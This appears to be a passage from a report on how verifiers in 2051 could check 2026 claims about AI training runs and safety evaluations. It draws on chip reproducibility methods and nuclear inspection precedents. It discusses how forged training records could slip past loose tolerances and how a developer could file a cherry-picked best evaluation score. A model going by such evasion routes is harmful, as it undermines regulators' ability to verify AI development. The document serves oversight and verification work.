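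A chip adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its design. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add each block of 16 products in two stages, while the later Hopper chips add all 16 at once and carry one more bit of precision. The order also depends on the software. According to *DiFR* (2025), which concerns checks on finished models, it can change with how busy the server is, because the server groups requests differently under different loads.

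Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so after thousands of steps two honestly conducted runs can end with noticeably different weights. A verifier who repeated the whole 2026 run and got a different model would therefore learn very little about whether the original claim was true.

Researchers have found several ways around this, at very different prices.

| Method | Where the results match exactly | What the tests covered | Cost |
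|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable settings, used in *ReplayAudit* | The same type of chip with the same software | 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 13% to 77% more time per step |
| Gensyn's software, used for *OPEN-1B* | NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | A full training run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | About five times standard training |
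| Imitating the chip, as in *Hawkeye* | An ordinary processor copying a known NVIDIA chip | Matrix multiplication only | Almost nothing for the developer, but slow for the verifier |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact results are generally not guaranteed across chip designs or software versions. An archive has to expect both to change, and in a large cluster, a single component that behaves unpredictably is enough to prevent an exact match. The paper also cites an argument from the US Software Engineering Institute that people exaggerate the difficulty of repeatability, since it is ordinary engineering once random seeds and parallel work are carefully controlled. That may be fair for one machine in 2026, but an archive's records have to be checked on later hardware and software.

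The repeatable settings in *ReplayAudit* could be a reasonable choice for a regulator who plans to check within a year or two. They do little for a verifier in 2051, who won't have the same chips. Gensyn's approach would work much better then, but it would have made the run in the invented case take five times as many chip-hours, or more than 60 million, and no company is likely to use that much computing voluntarily.

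Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every hundred training steps, all the training data and a tool for repeating any step. At the speeds they report, one of their chips would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and more than two years to repeat the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Their library for exact arithmetic is proprietary to Gensyn, which is a serious weakness for an archive. The paper does explain the library's main rules, such as always adding numbers in the same order and treating extremely small numbers as zero. A full written specification would let a programmer in 2051 rebuild the library if Gensyn had closed.

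### When the 2026 chips no longer run

The method in *Hawkeye* seems the most promising for records that already exist, because it doesn't require the developer to have trained the model in any special way. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips, worked out how each generation rounds, and wrote software that imitates them. The software matched the real chips on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The verifier must know which chip did the original work, which is another reason to record it.

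The imitation doesn't yet cover whole models or operations such as attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. Researchers also need working chips to discover how they round, so this has to be done while the chips of 2026 still run. Archives should keep the resulting software with the logs.

Without an exact imitation, the verifier has to accept an approximate match. The usual measure of error is the distance between the repeated and recorded results, divided by how far the weights moved in the repeated segment. A perfect repeat gives an error of 0, and a record in which the weights never moved gives an error of 1. It is hard to decide how large an honest error can be. *SciCheck* sets its limit by repeating honest segments on the verifier's own equipment, and for an image classifier the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A limit near 0.84 would let a forged record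 pass even if it differed greatly from the repeated result.

A verifier in 2051 couldn't measure how much the results of honest runs on two chips differed in 2026. The developer could measure this now by repeating a few segments on two types of chip and archiving the differences. Without those measurements, a moderate mismatch in 2051 would be almost impossible to interpret. Even with them, a tolerance can let a forger build up small changes unnoticed, as Xia and colleagues warn. An exact match is much more valuable because it avoids this problem.

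### How inspectors checked old nuclear claims

Nuclear inspectors have had to check production that ended years earlier, working from incomplete records and sometimes in plants that no longer ran. South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to decide whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium. By then, the main enrichment plant, which had begun operating in the 1970s, was partly dismantled.

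The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) calls this fortunate. The inspectors compared the plant's accounts with its operating logs, its transfers of material and its electricity use, for which data existed from 1980. They also measured the uranium itself. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from a US government laboratory, one inspector recalls recalculating 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

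Several countries' agencies, including the FBI, also tested samples of the records' paper and ink, and all arrived at the right dates. The same inspector never doubted the records, because the people who wrote them had habits that seemed impossible to fake. That argument won't help much with AI logs, because by 2051 software could easily invent a convincing history of typing errors and crashed jobs. Digital files also have no ink to test, so a timestamp from 2026 has to establish their date, as the ink did for the South African records.

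The uranium accounts didn't balance perfectly. The plant's managers had put little value on the leftover depleted uranium and hadn't measured it carefully. The IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation and concluded that it had found "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. AI companies' records have similar weaknesses. A billing system may record a customer's work to the second but hardly record an internal experiment at all.

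The inspectors correctly found no evidence of a nuclear test at a military site in the Kalahari Desert, but the 1992 report didn't say that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. South Africa admitted the weapons programme in March 1993, and inspectors later filled in the test site with sand and cement. According to PNNL, the inspectors already suspected the programme because the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could have needed. A verifier of AI records could similarly ask whether a training run's declared purpose explains its size.

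After checking the programme's papers, the inspectors burned them in the desert to keep the weapon designs from spreading. The inspectors' own notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and the inspector who led the work says he does not know what happened to them.

North Korea's records led to a less satisfactory result. In May 2008 it gave the United States 18,822 pages from the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where it made plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association, they included daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986. The American envoy said the records appeared to be a complete set (Washington Times, 2008). American estimates of the plutonium stock ranged from 65 to 110 pounds. The records could have narrowed that range, but outsiders were unable to confirm them.

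The graphite around the reactor's fuel offered a way to do so. The fuel had been replaced several times, but the graphite had been there from the start. Neutrons from the fuel gradually change the impurities in graphite, so a sample shows roughly how much the reactor has run and therefore how much plutonium it could have made. In comments published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the physicist David Albright praised an agreement that would have allowed such a study. But Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency* (2008) reports that North Korea withdrew its offer to inspectors within months of handing over the papers. The study apparently never took place, which limited the use of the records, however complete they looked.

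### What an AI run leaves behind

An AI chip has no equivalent of the graphite. Once new work has overwritten its memory, a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Wear might show that the chip was used heavily, but not what it was used for.

Electricity records are also less informative here than they were in South Africa. An enrichment plant does only one kind of work, so its power use follows its output. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training without much change in its monthly bill, so the bill helps mainly if the building did nothing but the training run. In that case, at about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the declared run of 26 days would use 15 gigawatt-hours. A run of 10^26 operations on the same chips at the same efficiency would take 145 days and use 83 gigawatt-hours, and the power company's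 records would easily show the difference. The recordings of electrical current that Kimpson tested can distinguish training from other work directly, but only if somebody made them properly at the time.

Dates in outside records can help test a claim. Suppose the supplier's invoices show that the 20,000 chips arrived in September 2026, and newspapers show that the model went on sale in December. A 145-day run on those chips could not have fitted between those dates. Both sources are independent of the developer and unconnected to the treaty. The developer could still have rented other chips, so the verifier would also want the accounts of large cloud companies.

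If customers or researchers kept copies of the released model, those are evidence too. A model can often complete passages from its training data, which may expose a false list of sources, though failing to complete a passage doesn't show that the passage wasn't in the data. A model's ability also gives a very rough idea of the computing power used to train it, but this is weak evidence because the developer might have had a better algorithm or trained on the output of a larger model.

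*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblowers will be effective for many kinds of claim. An engineer who was 35 in 2026 would be 60 in 2051, so the verifier may still find people who worked on the run. They are the best source on undeclared work, which may have left no records. They will remember exact token counts poorly, but most would remember whether a run took one month or five.

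### Repeating an old evaluation

The evaluation log in the invented case records that the model answered three of 500 dangerous requests. No AI safety score is 25 years old yet, so nobody has tried to reproduce one after that long.

If the verifier grades the 500 logged answers again and finds that 20 are dangerous, either the original grading was wrong or the standard has changed. The wording of the answers hasn't changed, so the verifier can read them to see which.

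With the weights, the verifier can also test whether this model produced those answers. *DiFR* notes that a finished model can give identical output each time if the software is designed to do so and everything else, including the chip, stays the same. The answers would probably differ in places on 2051 machines, so the verifier would need a statistical test. It could, for example, feed each recorded answer back into the model and measure how likely the model was to choose each word. Small rounding differences would barely affect the result. If the model assigned very low probabilities to many of the recorded words, the answers probably came from another model or from different settings.

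A full rerun would have to produce about 12 dangerous answers for the difference from three to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so eight or nine would not be enough.

The grader can cause more problems than the model. If nobody kept the AI system that marked the answers in 2026, the verifier has to use people or a newer system, which may be stricter. The verifier can correct for this by first having the new grader mark the old answers. If it finds nine dangerous answers where the original grader found three, the verifier should compare the rerun's count with nine.

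Even a perfect rerun can't show whether the developer ran the test several times and filed only the best result. Suppose the model gives seven dangerous answers in an average run. One run would then have about an 8% chance of producing three or fewer, but the best of ten runs would have a 57% chance. If the developer had filed such a score, a verifier could repeat the test a hundred times, estimate the average closely, and see that the score was flattering. But unless somebody had recorded every run in 2026, the verifier couldn't tell whether the developer had been lucky once or had run the test ten times.
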